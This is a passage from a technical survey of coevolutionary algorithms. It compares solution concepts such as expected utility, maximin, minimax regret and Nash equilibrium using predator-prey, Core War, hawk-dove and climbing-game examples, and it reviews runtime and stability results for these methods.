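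3. The ten predators evolve against the ten prey. Each produces a mutated copy in every generation, and the copy replaces its parent if it scores at least as well.
4. The algorithm ranks the original 80 predators and the ten evolved ones by their results against all 80 prey, and keeps the top 80.

The last step filters out what Simione and Nolfi call opportunistic changes. It is likely to discard a predator that got better against its ten training opponents but worse against the other 70. Machine-learning engineers guard against overfitting in much the same way, by checking a model on data held back from training.

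The ranking in step 4 weights each result by the opponent's own average score, so results against strong prey count for more. Simione and Nolfi describe their goal as performance against all possible opponents, but these weights imply a distribution that favours competent ones. So does their rejection of random opponents, which they argue never improve and so can't teach an agent to beat strong ones. Random opponents would be the ideal sample if the goal were an equal-weight average over all possible controllers, but most of those controllers would be hopeless, and a predator tuned to catch them would be of little use.

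They ran the method five times for 150,000 generations. Predators from the end of the run scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey of their own time, so the prey had improved greatly and the predators still did well against the old ones. To see whether the robots were also improving against future opponents, they tested earlier robots against the final generation. By this measure, predators kept improving until about generation 80,000 and prey until about 120,000. With only five runs, the statistical tests could easily miss slower gains after that.

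A conventional algorithm, in which all 80 robots evolved against all 80 opponents, showed no lasting progress of either kind, even though it ran 64 times as many pairings per generation during evolution. Evidently, a bigger sample of current opponents was not enough. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the filter, because the conventional version also lacked the small groups and the fixed opponents within each phase. The final opponents are also a weaker check than opponents from a separate run, because they descended from ones the earlier robots had met.

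### Training against a growing pool

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) ran that check in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, comparing four methods on a similar predator and prey task. They ran each method ten times, with a budget of 75 billion simulation steps per run. They then took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Three of the methods train against stored past opponents, and one of these three is a variant of MaxSolve, de Jong's archive for maximum expected utility. The fourth, Generalist, is an updated version of the 2019 method and stores no past opponents.

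| Method | Opponents during training | Average score of champion predators |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random picks from all past champions | 0.282 |
| Maxsolve* | Random picks from up to 25,000 past champions, with weaker ones removed | 0.335 |
| Archive* | Random picks from the past champions of ten populations | 0.415 |
| Generalist | Ten current opponents, with the full 80 used as a check | 0.572 |

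All four methods made progress overall, but only Generalist improved in every phase of the run. Archive* did significantly better than Archive, which suggests that a growing pool is weak partly because a single population fills it with opponents that are too similar.

A growing pool did better in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others by overwriting their instructions. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and mutate the warriors. In each round, the algorithm evolves one new warrior against the champions of all earlier rounds, then adds the winner to the pool, where it stays unchanged.

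To measure generality, they matched warriors one on one against 317 human-written warriors that the algorithm had not trained against, and calculated the share that each defeated or tied. This share is expected utility for pass-or-fail tests, with equal weight on each of the 317 opponents. Training differs slightly because the new warrior faces all the earlier champions in one battle, and the expectation in the formula is over random starting conditions, not opponents. The survivors split points at every time step, so a warrior can gain when two rivals destroy each other.

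Training against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors defeated or tied 96.3% of the 294, but the average warrior defeated or tied only 27.9%. With repeated rounds, average generality rose across 96 runs, and one of the better warriors defeated or tied 84.5% of the 317.

Generality rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so the growing pool can't fully explain the increase. The pool did clearly reduce cycling. Intransitive triplets of warriors were 77% rarer with a history of ten champions than with a history of one. As with the Hall of Fame, the scoring rule also changes less as the pool grows.

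Warriors from separate runs became somewhat more alike in how they fared against the human-written programs, though not in their code. This is surprising, because one would expect each run to settle somewhere different. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs, but it suggests that in this game the choice of past opponents matters less than one might fear. It is unclear whether the same holds for predators and prey, and the plain archive's low scores there give reason to doubt it.

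### Rare failures

Expected utility is attractive mainly because it is convenient. Each learner gets a single score, so any two can be compared, and a modest random sample of tests gives a usable estimate of that score. A designer who knows how often each situation will occur and can accept an occasional bad result has little reason to use another solution concept.

The drawback is that a learner can fail completely on some tests and still have the best average. If a group of tests has total probability ε, failing all of them lowers a pass-or-fail average by only ε. The Core War warrior with 84.5% lost to 49 of the 317 human-written programs, and its score would be the same whichever 49 they were. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a champion predator that is generally effective but helpless against one prey, whose back-and-forth movement makes the predator spin on the spot. Failing completely against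 one of 40 prey lowers the average by at most 0.025.

Random sampling will usually miss such a case. If a weakness shows up on one test in a thousand, a sample of 64 tests has a 94% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 tests. Evolved tests can find the weakness much sooner, as Hillis's parasites did, but the average over them no longer estimates the average the designer asked for. It therefore makes sense to train against evolved opponents and compare the finished learners on a fresh random sample from D. Even then, a designer who finds the spinning predator can't use expected utility to reject it unless that prey is common or the outcome scale penalizes the failure heavily.

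## Best worst case: the candidate whose poorest result is highest

A designer who judges predators by their worst result can reject the spinning predator on the evidence of one prey, as long as some other predator has a higher lowest score. This concept, maximin, picks the learner L that attains

max_L min_T G(L, T)

The formula contains no distribution D, so the designer doesn't need to know how often each test will occur. When lower outcomes are better, the rule becomes min max, or minimax.

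### The order of max and min

Maximin describes a designer who commits to a learner before an opponent, who knows the choice, picks the test. In the reverse order, min_T max_L G(L, T), the opponent commits to a test and the designer responds to it. Moving second can't hurt, so

max_L min_T G(L, T) ≤ min_T max_L G(L, T)

In the A, B, C, D table, the left side is 4, from B. The right side is 9, because every test has some learner that scores 9 on it.

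The two sides are equal when the table has a saddle point, a cell that is lowest in its row and highest in its column. With A left out, the table has one at B and t1, where the outcome is 4. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player mixes. Here, no other learner does better than B on t1, and no other test gives B less than 4. When there is a saddle point, the maximin learner is also an equilibrium strategy, and no mixture of learners can guarantee a higher outcome. Adding A raises the highest outcome in column t1 from 4 to 9 and removes the saddle point.

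With A in the table, the best mixture, half A and half C, averages 4.5 on every test, which is more than any single learner can guarantee. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in finite zero-sum games the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter once both players may mix, and here the value is 4.5 in either order. But mixing doesn't always help the learner when there is no saddle point. Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors, but not the opponent, had a fourth move that always drew. That move would guarantee 0, the same as the equal mixture of the other three.

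### Finding the worst test

Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, points out that evaluating even one learner by this concept means solving a minimization problem over the tests. If each test is a string of n bits, there are 2^n tests to search.

A random sample is much less useful for estimating a worst case than for estimating an average. The lowest outcome in a sample is never below the true lowest, so every estimate is either right or too high, and selection favours learners whose weaknesses the sample missed. If the sample misses a learner's only failure, the learner's estimated average barely changes, but its estimated worst case rises from 0 to 1.

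A targeted search for the worst test can also be infeasible. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) study a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of computing resources, each with a limited budget for moves. They prove that deciding whether an attacker can reach a given payoff against one fixed defender is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. As long as both players stay within budget, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the defender's true worst result is just as hard to find. They therefore judge defenders by their lowest payoff against the best attackers that the competing algorithms produced. A stronger attack that none of the algorithms found could change how the defenders compare.

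Coevolution searches for the worst tests and the best learners at the same time. But the worst test for one learner may be easy for another. For example, t3 is the worst test for A and the best for C. The test population therefore has to hold several tests, each the worst for some promising learner.

### Six ways to score the tests

Branke and Rosenbusch (2008), in *New Approaches to Coevolutionary Worst-Case Optimization*, compared six rules for deciding which tests survive. They treat outcomes as costs, so lower is better for the learner. Every version scores a learner by its highest cost over the current tests. Their worked example has six learners and six tests:

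| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| s2 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| s3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| s4 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| s5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| s6 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The best learner is s5, and t4 is the test that shows its worst case. The six rules are:

- **Maximin scoring**, the classical rule, gives a test the lowest cost that it imposes on any learner. It gives t4 only 2, because s2 handles t4 easily, while t3 gets the top score of 7.
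- **Jensen's method** ranks the tests by difficulty for each learner separately. A test's score is the highest rank it reaches, plus a bonus if it reaches that rank for several learners.
- **Worst Case** goes through the learners from best to worst and keeps the hardest test for each.
- **Average Greedy** starts with the best learner's hardest test, then repeatedly adds the test that most raises the learners' average highest cost.
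- **Distance Greedy** starts the same way, then adds the test that most widens the gap between the best learner and its closest rival.
- **Ranking Greedy** also starts the same way, then adds the test that best preserves the order of all the learners.

The last four were new, and all of them rank t4 first. Jensen's method also ranks t4 first here, though it doesn't always rank the best learner's hardest test first. Under maximin scoring, t4 ties for last and is probably eliminated. If only the two top-scoring tests, t2 and t3, survive, then s3 and s5 both have a highest cost of 7, and selection can no longer favor s5, the better candidate.

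The trouble with maximin scoring comes from the order of max and min. Finding the learner whose highest loss is lowest is the min max problem. Scoring each test by its lowest loss over the learners solves the max min problem instead. The two problems have the same answer only if there is a saddle point.

Branke and Rosenbusch tested the rules on two functions of a learner number s and a test number t, averaging the results over 400 runs. Learners try to minimize the function. In both cases, the worst test for any learner is t = s, and the best learner is s = 0. The first function, 2st − t², has a saddle point. Once the tests settle at t = 0, the function is 0 for every learner, so none gains by moving away from s = 0. Every rule reached the optimum on this function, although maximin scoring was slower and Jensen's rule needed a larger population.

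The second function has no saddle point at the optimum. When the tests settle near 0, learners can do better by moving away from the optimum, and the tests then follow them. No rule converged to the optimum. Average Greedy and Ranking Greedy came closest, while maximin scoring ended with learners worse than the random ones it began with. Worst Case began very well and then deteriorated, probably because the same few tests were the worst for all the learners and the algorithm filled the remaining places at random.

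Mutation size also affected the results, which were best on the second function when the tests' mutation steps were a little more than twice as large as the learners'. Tests have to overshoot the learners, not just trail behind them, to drive them back to 0. Both functions are very simple, with one number per individual, so the ranking of the four new rules may not carry over to harder problems. The failure of maximin scoring has a clearer explanation and seems more likely to carry over.

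### Free lunches

Under maximin, an algorithm can safely skip some encounters. Suppose it has run B on all three tests in the A, B, C, D table and found that B's lowest score is 4. It can then rule out C and D after t1, where they score 0 and 3, whatever they would score on the other tests. If it takes the tests in order, the algorithm needs 8 encounters instead of 12.

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready showed that some coevolutionary algorithms are better than others on average over all possible problems. This was surprising because they had earlier proved the no-free-lunch theorem, that any two search algorithms that never repeat an evaluation perform equally well on average over all possible fitness functions. That theorem assumes that performance depends only on the values the search has seen, but a maximin learner's performance also depends on its outcomes on tests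 the search never ran.

Their smallest example has two learners, two tests and two possible outcomes, 1/2 and 1, which makes 16 possible tables. Suppose the first learner has scored 1/2 on the second test and the second learner has scored 1. Four tables fit these results. The first learner's worst case is 1/2 in all four, while the second learner's is 1/2 in two of them and 1 in the other two. Choosing the second learner therefore gives an average worst case of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the first.

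The general proof works the same way. It compares two algorithms that run the same encounters. One then picks the learner with the highest expected worst case, and the other picks the learner with the lowest. This proves that free lunches exist, but nobody would use the losing algorithm.

A second, more informative comparison uses as many learners as tests and allows one encounter per learner. One algorithm uses all its encounters to run a single learner on every test, and the other runs every learner on the same test. Both then choose the learner with the highest expected worst case. With ten learners, ten tests and outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an expected worst case of 0.091 with no testing, 0.100 with one test per learner and 0.123 with one learner tested fully. Full testing is better on average but worse on a minority of problems. Wolpert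 and Macready sometimes describe the winning algorithms as superior for all problems, a stronger claim than these averages support.

The second learner also keeps its advantage against opponents who don't always find the worst test. In the 16-table example, it stayed ahead by 1/4 against opponents who know only some of the outcomes and otherwise pick tests at random, at every level of opponent knowledge that Wolpert and Macready tried.

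These results give little indication of how much a designer would gain in practice. They average over all possible tables, which treats outcomes as unrelated, but similar learners usually do similarly on similar tests. The rule for skipping encounters still applies to real problems, but it requires a guaranteed minimum for at least one learner. Without a proof, establishing that minimum means running the learner on every test, which is impossible for a 149-cell automaton. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) still lists coevolutionary free lunches among topics that researchers have not properly explored.

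In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) treat having no free lunch as a property of a solution concept. They compare the answers that algorithms return, using a preference relation that works for any solution concept. One answer is preferred to another if every context in which the second counts as a solution is part of a larger context in which the first does. A solution concept has no free lunch if, for any two algorithms, the possible outcome tables can be paired so that the first algorithm's answer on each table ranks the same as the second algorithm's answer on the paired table.

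This relation is rather coarse for maximin. Service notes in his thesis that a preferred learner always has a higher lowest outcome, but the converse does not hold. He suggests comparing the lowest outcomes directly, which distinguishes more learners but works only for maximin. Free lunches also exist under the Pareto concept, as Service and Tauritz (2009) found in *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*.

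### How long the search takes

Runtime analysis asks how many encounters an algorithm needs before it first finds a solution, and how that number grows with the size of the problem. Lehre proved such a result for a game called Bilinear, in work first published in 2022. The learner x and the test y are strings of n bits, and only their numbers of 1s matter. Writing these as |x| and |y|, the outcome is

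G(x, y) = |y|(|x| − βn) − αn|x| = (|x| − βn)(|y| − αn) − αβn²

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. A learner with exactly βn ones gets −αβn² on every test. With more ones than that, it does worse against a test of all 0s, and with fewer, it does worse against a test of all 1s. The maximin learner therefore has βn ones, and the game has a saddle point where the test has αn.

Learners and tests tend to circle this point. When the tests have fewer than αn ones, the learners gain by losing ones. Once the learners have fewer than βn, the tests gain by adding ones. When the tests pass αn, the learners gain by adding ones, and once the learners pass βn, the tests gain by losing ones again.

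Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, selects learners and tests in pairs. It draws two pairs at random, (x1, y1) and (x2, y2), and keeps the first if

G(x1, y2) ≥ G(x1, y1) ≥ G(x2, y1)

and the second otherwise. The left inequality means that y1 is at least as hard for x1 as y2 is. The right one means that x1 does at least as well as x2 against y1. The algorithm then mutates the chosen pair and repeats until it has filled both new populations. This pairwise dominance is not a ranking, since Lehre shows that four pairs can form a ring in which each dominates the next.

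The theorem covers solutions within a tolerance ε of the saddle point, when α − ε is at least 4/5 and β is less than ε. With n = 100, α = 0.9, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm has to find a learner with fewer than 5 ones and a test with 80 to 89 ones. Random strings have about 50 ones, so at first both populations lose ones. Once enough learners have fewer than βn ones, the number of ones in the tests starts to rise toward αn.

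If the population size λ is at least 2000 ln n and grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the number of interactions exceeds

(2rc″λ/δ) · [λ²n + (23n/χ) ln(1/(β(1 − α + ε)))]

with probability at most about 1/r. Here r can be any number that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, c″ is any constant above 1, δ is a constant below 1/41, and χ is the average number of bits that mutation flips per string. With the smallest allowed population, the bound grows roughly as n(log n)³, whereas the number of strings grows as 2^n.

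The bound describes how the number of interactions grows with n, but it is useless as a practical estimate because it exceeds 10^15 at n = 100. The proof sets χ = ½ ln(42/(41(1 + δ))), which is below about 0.012, so mutation changes fewer than one copy in 80. Lehre and colleagues report that PDCoEA needs exponential time on any problem with a small enough set of solutions when χ is above ln 2 (about 0.69). They used χ = 0.3 in their own experiments. Lehre's experiments on Bilinear found the exact solution for all values of α and β, given suitable settings, so the proof's narrow conditions probably reflect the proof technique more than the algorithm.

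In *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023) changed only how an algorithm combines outcomes into a score. Their algorithm is simpler than PDCoEA and breeds each generation from one parent on each side. It found a Nash equilibrium of Bilinear efficiently when it scored individuals by their worst interaction, but needed exponential time with overwhelming probability when it used the average.

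The formula for G suggests why. The outcome is linear in |y|, so a learner's average over several tests equals its outcome against a test with the average number of ones. Unless that number is exactly αn, averaging pushes |x| toward one extreme or the other, and nothing rewards a learner for stopping at βn. Scoring by the worst interaction rewards stopping there when the tests lie on both sides of αn, because a learner that strays in either direction does worse against some of them. Scoring by the intended concept clearly helped here, unlike in Yo and de Jong's experiments.

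Both results concern a game with a saddle point, so they don't cover the instability that made all six of Branke and Rosenbusch's rules fail. They also consider only the time until a solution first appears, not whether the populations keep it, which Benford and Lehre studied in 2025.

### Impossible tests and minimax regret

Maximin is a sensible choice when one bad result would be ruinous, or when a real opponent will look for the learner's weakness. If the test set is complete and the minimum is correct, the learner will never do worse than that minimum, however the tests are chosen.

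The price is that one test can decide everything. The impossible test t4 made every learner tie, and a test that is merely absurd can be more misleading, because it still produces a ranking. Suppose a designer of the water network adds an earthquake that leaves almost every home dry, and the outcome is the number of homes, out of 100, that still have water:

| | Single break | Earthquake | Lowest outcome | Largest regret |
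|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement P | 60 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Placement Q | 95 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Maximin picks P, which saves one more home in the earthquake but loses 35 more in a single break. Under expected utility, the designer would choose P only if they believed the earthquake was more than 35 times as likely as a single break. With maximin, the designer doesn't have to estimate how likely a test is, but must still decide whether to include it in the set, which is no easier here.

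*Minimax regret* measures each outcome against the best that any learner attains on the same test. The regret of learner L on test T is

R(L, T) = max_L′ G(L′, T) − G(L, T)

and the concept picks the learner whose largest regret is smallest. P's largest regret is 95 − 60 = 35 and Q's is 5 − 4 = 1, so minimax regret picks Q. An impossible test has no influence, because every learner has zero regret on it. In the A, B, C, D table the best outcome on every test is 9, so regret is always 9 minus the outcome and the concept picks B, as maximin does. But when t4 is added, maximin ties and minimax regret still picks B. This is one reason why some methods of training AI agents choose scenarios by estimated regret.

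Computing regret requires two searches, one for the best learner on each test and one for the worst test for each learner. The choice between two learners can also depend on a third. If the designer also considers placement R, which supplies no homes after a single break but 60 after the earthquake, the largest regrets become 55 for P, 56 for Q and 95 for R. The choice then switches from Q to P, even though R is the worst of the three by this measure. Adding R can't make maximin switch between P and Q, because maximin compares them only by their own lowest outcomes.

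## Nash equilibrium and what selection does to it

Maximin and minimax regret both return a single learner, whereas a Nash equilibrium gives each player a mixed strategy, such as half A and half C in the A, B, C, D table. Let p be the first player's distribution over its individuals, q the second player's, and f1(p, q) and f2(p, q) their expected payoffs. The pair (p*, q*) is an equilibrium if

f1(p*, q*) ≥ f1(p, q*) for every p, and

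f2(p*, q*) ≥ f2(p*, q) for every q.

An equilibrium is *pure* if each of the two distributions puts all its weight on one individual.

In a zero-sum game, the first player's strategy from any equilibrium scores, on average, at least the value of the game against every opponent. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the search finds, because all equilibria have the same value and the players can take their strategies from different ones. Linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time if the payoff table is known (Lin, 2025, *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*). Coevolution is for games whose table is too large to write down.

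Other games come with no such promises. In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that costs 4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. The table shows the row player's payoff:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, with payoffs of 2 and 0. In the third, both play hawk half the time and average 0.5 each. Two doves would get 1 each, but either could switch to hawk and get 2. Playing the equilibrium mix also no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff. If the opponent always plays hawk, the opponent still averages 0.5, but the mixing player drops to −0.5.

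### Which selection methods can hold a mixture

A population can represent a mixed strategy by the share of individuals playing each pure strategy, so a population of half hawks and half doves represents a mixed equilibrium in which each is played half the time. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, asked which selection methods can bring a population to such an equilibrium. They used evolutionary game theory, which treats the population as infinitely large and tracks only the share playing each strategy. In the standard version, everyone plays everyone and offspring are exact copies of their parents, so only selection changes the shares. They studied simple symmetric games such as hawk-dove, where the payoffs don't sum to a constant and different strategies coexist at an equilibrium.

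Under fitness-proportional selection, which assigns offspring in proportion to score, every attractor (a state or set of states that nearby populations move toward) is a Nash equilibrium. Ficici and colleagues compared this method with truncation, tournament, linear ranking, Boltzmann, (μ, λ) and (μ + λ) selection. All except Boltzmann selection failed to reach the equilibrium mixture, whatever the settings. Their populations cycled, became chaotic or settled at points with no justification in game theory.

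One case is small enough to work by hand. Tiňo, Chong and Yao (2012), in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*, write out the update rules for several of these methods. Applied to the hawk-dove table from a start of 40% hawks, they give:

| Method | What it does | Hawks over five generations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | Offspring in proportion to score, with 2 added to every payoff so that none is negative | 40, 42, 43, 45, 46 |
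| Truncation | Replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% | 40, 60, 40, 60, 40 |
| Linear ranking | Gives the better strategy twice as many offspring per head | 40, 57, 40, 57, 40 |
| Tournament | Draws two individuals and copies the better one | 40, 64, 41, 65, 42 |
| (μ, λ), best half | Gives the best half two offspring each | 40, 80, 60, 20, 40 |
| (μ, λ), best third | Gives the best third three offspring each | 40, 100, 100, 100, 100 |

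Only fitness-proportional selection, in the first row, is converging toward 50% hawks. At 40% hawks, a hawk averages 0.8 and a dove 0.6. At 49%, the averages are 0.53 and 0.51. Fitness-proportional selection responds to the size of the difference between these scores, so its steps shrink as the population approaches the equilibrium. The other methods in the table use only the order of the scores. At 49% hawks, truncation still adds 20 percentage points, which takes the population past the equilibrium.

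The last row shows a stable point without justification. At 40% hawks, the best third is all hawks, so the next generation is too. Each of them scores −1. A dove among them would score 0, but doves can't come back without mutation.

Averaging over a cycle doesn't reliably recover the equilibrium either. Starting from 35%, truncation selection alternates between 35% and 55%, an average of 45%. Under tournament selection, any two nearby populations on the same side of 50% are further apart a generation later, so small differences keep growing and the population doesn't settle into a cycle, though it can appear to.

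Boltzmann selection weights an individual with score s by e^(βs), where a larger β means stronger selection. Because the weights depend on the size of the score differences, the population can reach the equilibrium mixture, but it can also overshoot. In this game, each generation multiplies a small deviation from one half by about 1 − β/2, so the deviation shrinks if β is below 4 and grows if β is above 4. Ficici and colleagues likewise report that Boltzmann selection reaches the mixture only if selection is weak enough, and otherwise cycles or becomes chaotic.

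The result for fitness-proportional selection shows where a population can settle, but not that it will settle there. In rock-paper-scissors, add 2 to every payoff so that a win is worth 3, a draw 2 and a loss 1. The population's average score is then always 2, and each generation multiplies each move's share by that move's score divided by 2. From 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, the three factors are 0.9, 1.25 and 0.85. For every mix of moves, the three factors average exactly 1. Three positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless all three equal 1, so the product of the three shares falls in every generation. That product is largest at the equilibrium, where each share is one third, so the population spirals away from it. Ficici and colleagues had picked games in which the equilibrium does attract under fitness-proportional selection, so the failure of the other methods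 is stronger evidence against them.

### How far to trust the simulated chaos

Tiňo and colleagues raised a different concern, about the simulations behind the reports of chaos. A rounded simulation is informative if some exact run of the model stays close to it throughout, which is called the shadowing property. They proved that truncation, (μ, λ), linear ranking and two forms of tournament selection lack this property in two-strategy games like hawk-dove. A population exactly at the equilibrium stays there, but one slightly off it jumps away by at least a fixed amount. A rounded run can therefore land on the equilibrium, stay there for any number of generations and then leave, which no exact run can do.

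Under the (μ, λ) rule with the best half, the share of hawks doubles each generation when it is below one half, and doubles and then drops by 1 when it is above one half. In exact arithmetic, a population that starts at 0.4 cycles through 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 forever. A computer stores 0.4 as a binary fraction with a limited number of digits, and each generation shifts those digits one place to the left. In standard double precision, the digits run out after 52 generations, leaving the share at exactly 0.5, where it stays. This rounding artifact looks as if selection had found the Nash equilibrium.

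Tiňo and colleagues extend the warning to real populations, because a finite population can only take certain shares and so also differs slightly from the infinite model. Their proof shows that a guarantee is missing, and it relies on runs that land exactly on the equilibrium. They accept that such runs could be called rare, but reply that in the best-half example, the starting points that lead to the equilibrium are arbitrarily close to every other starting point.

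Their criticism weakens the claims of chaos more than the claim of failure, because a single step of truncation's update rule is enough to show, without simulation, that truncation can't close in on the mixture. Their proof also doesn't cover Boltzmann selection, which has no such jump.

In coevolution, changing the selection method changes where the search can end up, whereas in ordinary evolution it mostly changes how fast the search goes and how easily it gets stuck. The selection method is therefore part of the solution concept that a coevolutionary algorithm implements. A designer who wants a mixture of strategies can also store it outside the population, in an archive such as Nash Memory. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) states that Nash Memory guarantees steady progress toward an equilibrium, but only in symmetric games.

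### Good teams and stable teams

In cooperative coevolution, a population can reach an equilibrium and still disappoint the designer. The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced, shows how. Two partners each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table:

| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
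| First player: 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First player: 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best team plays action 1 on both sides. But if an algorithm scores each action by its average payoff with a partner who chooses at random, the first player's actions score −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, and the second player's score −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action 3 scores highest for both players, and the team's payoff is 5.

That isn't an equilibrium, so the populations keep moving. If the second player stays with action 3, the first does better with action 2, for a payoff of 6. The second player's best reply is then action 2, for a payoff of 7. The populations stop there because if either player moves to action 1 alone, both get −30.

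The team worth 11 is also an equilibrium, but reaching it requires both players to change at once. If the partners are split between actions 1 and 2, action 1 scores higher only when more than 37/78 of them, about 47%, play it. Players also can't combine actions from different equilibria, as they can in a zero-sum game. If one player takes its action from the team worth 11 and the other takes its action from the team worth 7, they score −30.

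In 2003, Panait, Wiegand and Luke, in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, proposed scoring individuals more optimistically. Their score is

(1 − δ) × (reward with current partners) + δ × (best reward with any partner)

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 the score no longer depends on who the current partners are. The first player's actions score 11, 7 and 5 in every generation, and the problem becomes ordinary evolution with a fixed fitness function. Full optimism has its own difficulty, though. If two teams are equally good, the infinite-population model settles on a mixture of both, and the partners will sometimes mismatch.

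The climbing game requires more optimism when the penalty is larger. With partners who choose at random, both players favor action 1 once δ exceeds 2/3 for a penalty of −30, about 0.95 for −300, and about 0.9995 for −30,000. Panait and colleagues ran the infinite-population model from 500 random starting points, with penalties from −30 to −30,000. They found that the change from missing the best team to finding it became more abrupt as the penalty grew.

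The best possible reward is unknown in practice, so the algorithm used the highest reward that each strategy had earned so far in the run. δ started at 1 and fell steadily to 0 by three quarters of the way through the run. The experiments compared this method with plain coevolution, using 100 runs per setting, on the climbing game, a similar game with penalties, and Two Peaks, a continuous problem with one low, broad peak and one high, narrow peak. Individuals were either single actions or probability distributions over actions.

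The biased version found the best team at least as often as the plain version in every setting. The difference in average fitness was significant at the 95% level in the climbing game with distributions and in Two Peaks with single actions. But when individuals were single actions, plain coevolution also found the best team in every run of the climbing game, probably because its evaluation was already optimistic. It tried each individual with two partners, one random and one the previous generation's best, and kept the higher result. The calculation with average partners therefore overstates the danger for this algorithm.

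On Two Peaks with distributions, neither version found the higher peak. The biased runs first moved toward it, at least with only eight actions, but then moved to the broad peak as δ fell. Longer runs with more encounters per evaluation fixed this, which suggests that the schedule for δ needs tuning for each problem. Storing the best reward for every strategy, which is easy with three actions, also becomes hard with millions.

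*Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) studied a related remedy, in which lenient agents ignore low rewards that may come from a mismatched teammate. One way to do this is to try an action with several partners and keep only the best result. In the climbing game with random partners, the best of two encounters isn't quite enough, because action 3 still averages highest for the second player. With the best of three, action 1 averages 6.63 for both players, compared with 5.37 for the first player's next best action and 5.52 for the second player's. The paper found that lenience makes the best team more likely, and that the degree of lenience matters far more than which learning algorithm the agents use.

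Both remedies change the target from a stable team to the best attainable team. That suits a designer who controls both partners. If one partner might choose the wrong action or is outside the designer's control, action 1 risks a payoff of −30, while action 3 never yields less than 0.

### Keeping an equilibrium after finding it

Benford and Lehre study whether mutation destroys an equilibrium that the search has found, and they deal mainly with *strict* Nash equilibria. In their version, the solution is a set A of strategies for the first player and a set B for the second. Against any member of B, every strategy in A must score strictly higher than every strategy outside A, and likewise with the players reversed. Hawk-dove's mixture doesn't qualify because hawks and doves tie at the equilibrium, and rock-paper-scissors fails for the same reason. The team worth 11 in the climbing game qualifies.

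The algorithms have two populations of size λ. If a share a of the first population lies in A and a share b of the second lies in B, then a share ab of all pairs is on the solution. An algorithm is *γ-stable* if, from any start with at least a share γ of pairs on the solution, the chance of falling to γ or below within e^(cλ) generations is at most e^(−cλ), for some positive c that doesn't depend on λ. This is close to the strongest guarantee possible, because mutation has a tiny chance in any generation of destroying every copy of the solution at once, so no algorithm of this kind with nontrivial mutation can keep the solution for longer than exponential time.

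The main tool compares the solution pairs that selection adds with those that mutation removes. Suppose mutation leaves a selected pair unchanged with probability q. If selection picks a solution member from the first population with probability at least α and from the second with probability at least β, the expected share of solution pairs in the next generation is at least about qαβ. The algorithm is γ-stable if this bound exceeds γ for every split of γ between the two populations.

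For the pairwise-dominance algorithm PDCoEA, which draws two pairs and keeps the first only if it dominates the second, α is easy to find when the equilibrium is a single pair (x*, y*). There are two ways for selection to pick x*:

- Both drawn pairs contain x*, which has probability a². The choice between them then doesn't matter.
- Exactly one of them contains x*, which has probability 2a(1 − a). If the first pair's test is y*, which has probability b, the comparison is sure to keep x*, because x* does strictly better against y* than any rival.

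Adding these gives α = a² + 2a(1 − a)b, and β is the same with a and b exchanged. The worst split is the even one, a = b = √γ. The condition then becomes

q > (3√γ − 2γ)^(−2)

At γ = 9/16, where three quarters of each population is on the equilibrium, the right side is 64/81, or about 0.79. Selection raises the share in each population from 75% to about 84%, which raises the share of pairs with both members on the equilibrium to 71%. Mutation may then undo only part of that gain. If both populations mutate equally, mutation may change at most one copy in nine.

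This is the most mutation the formula allows. At γ = 1/4 and γ = 1 the right side equals 1, so the formula allows none, and below 1/4 there is no guarantee. Benford and Lehre also prove that the bound is the best possible for this class of problems, since on some of them the algorithm is unstable whenever q is below it.

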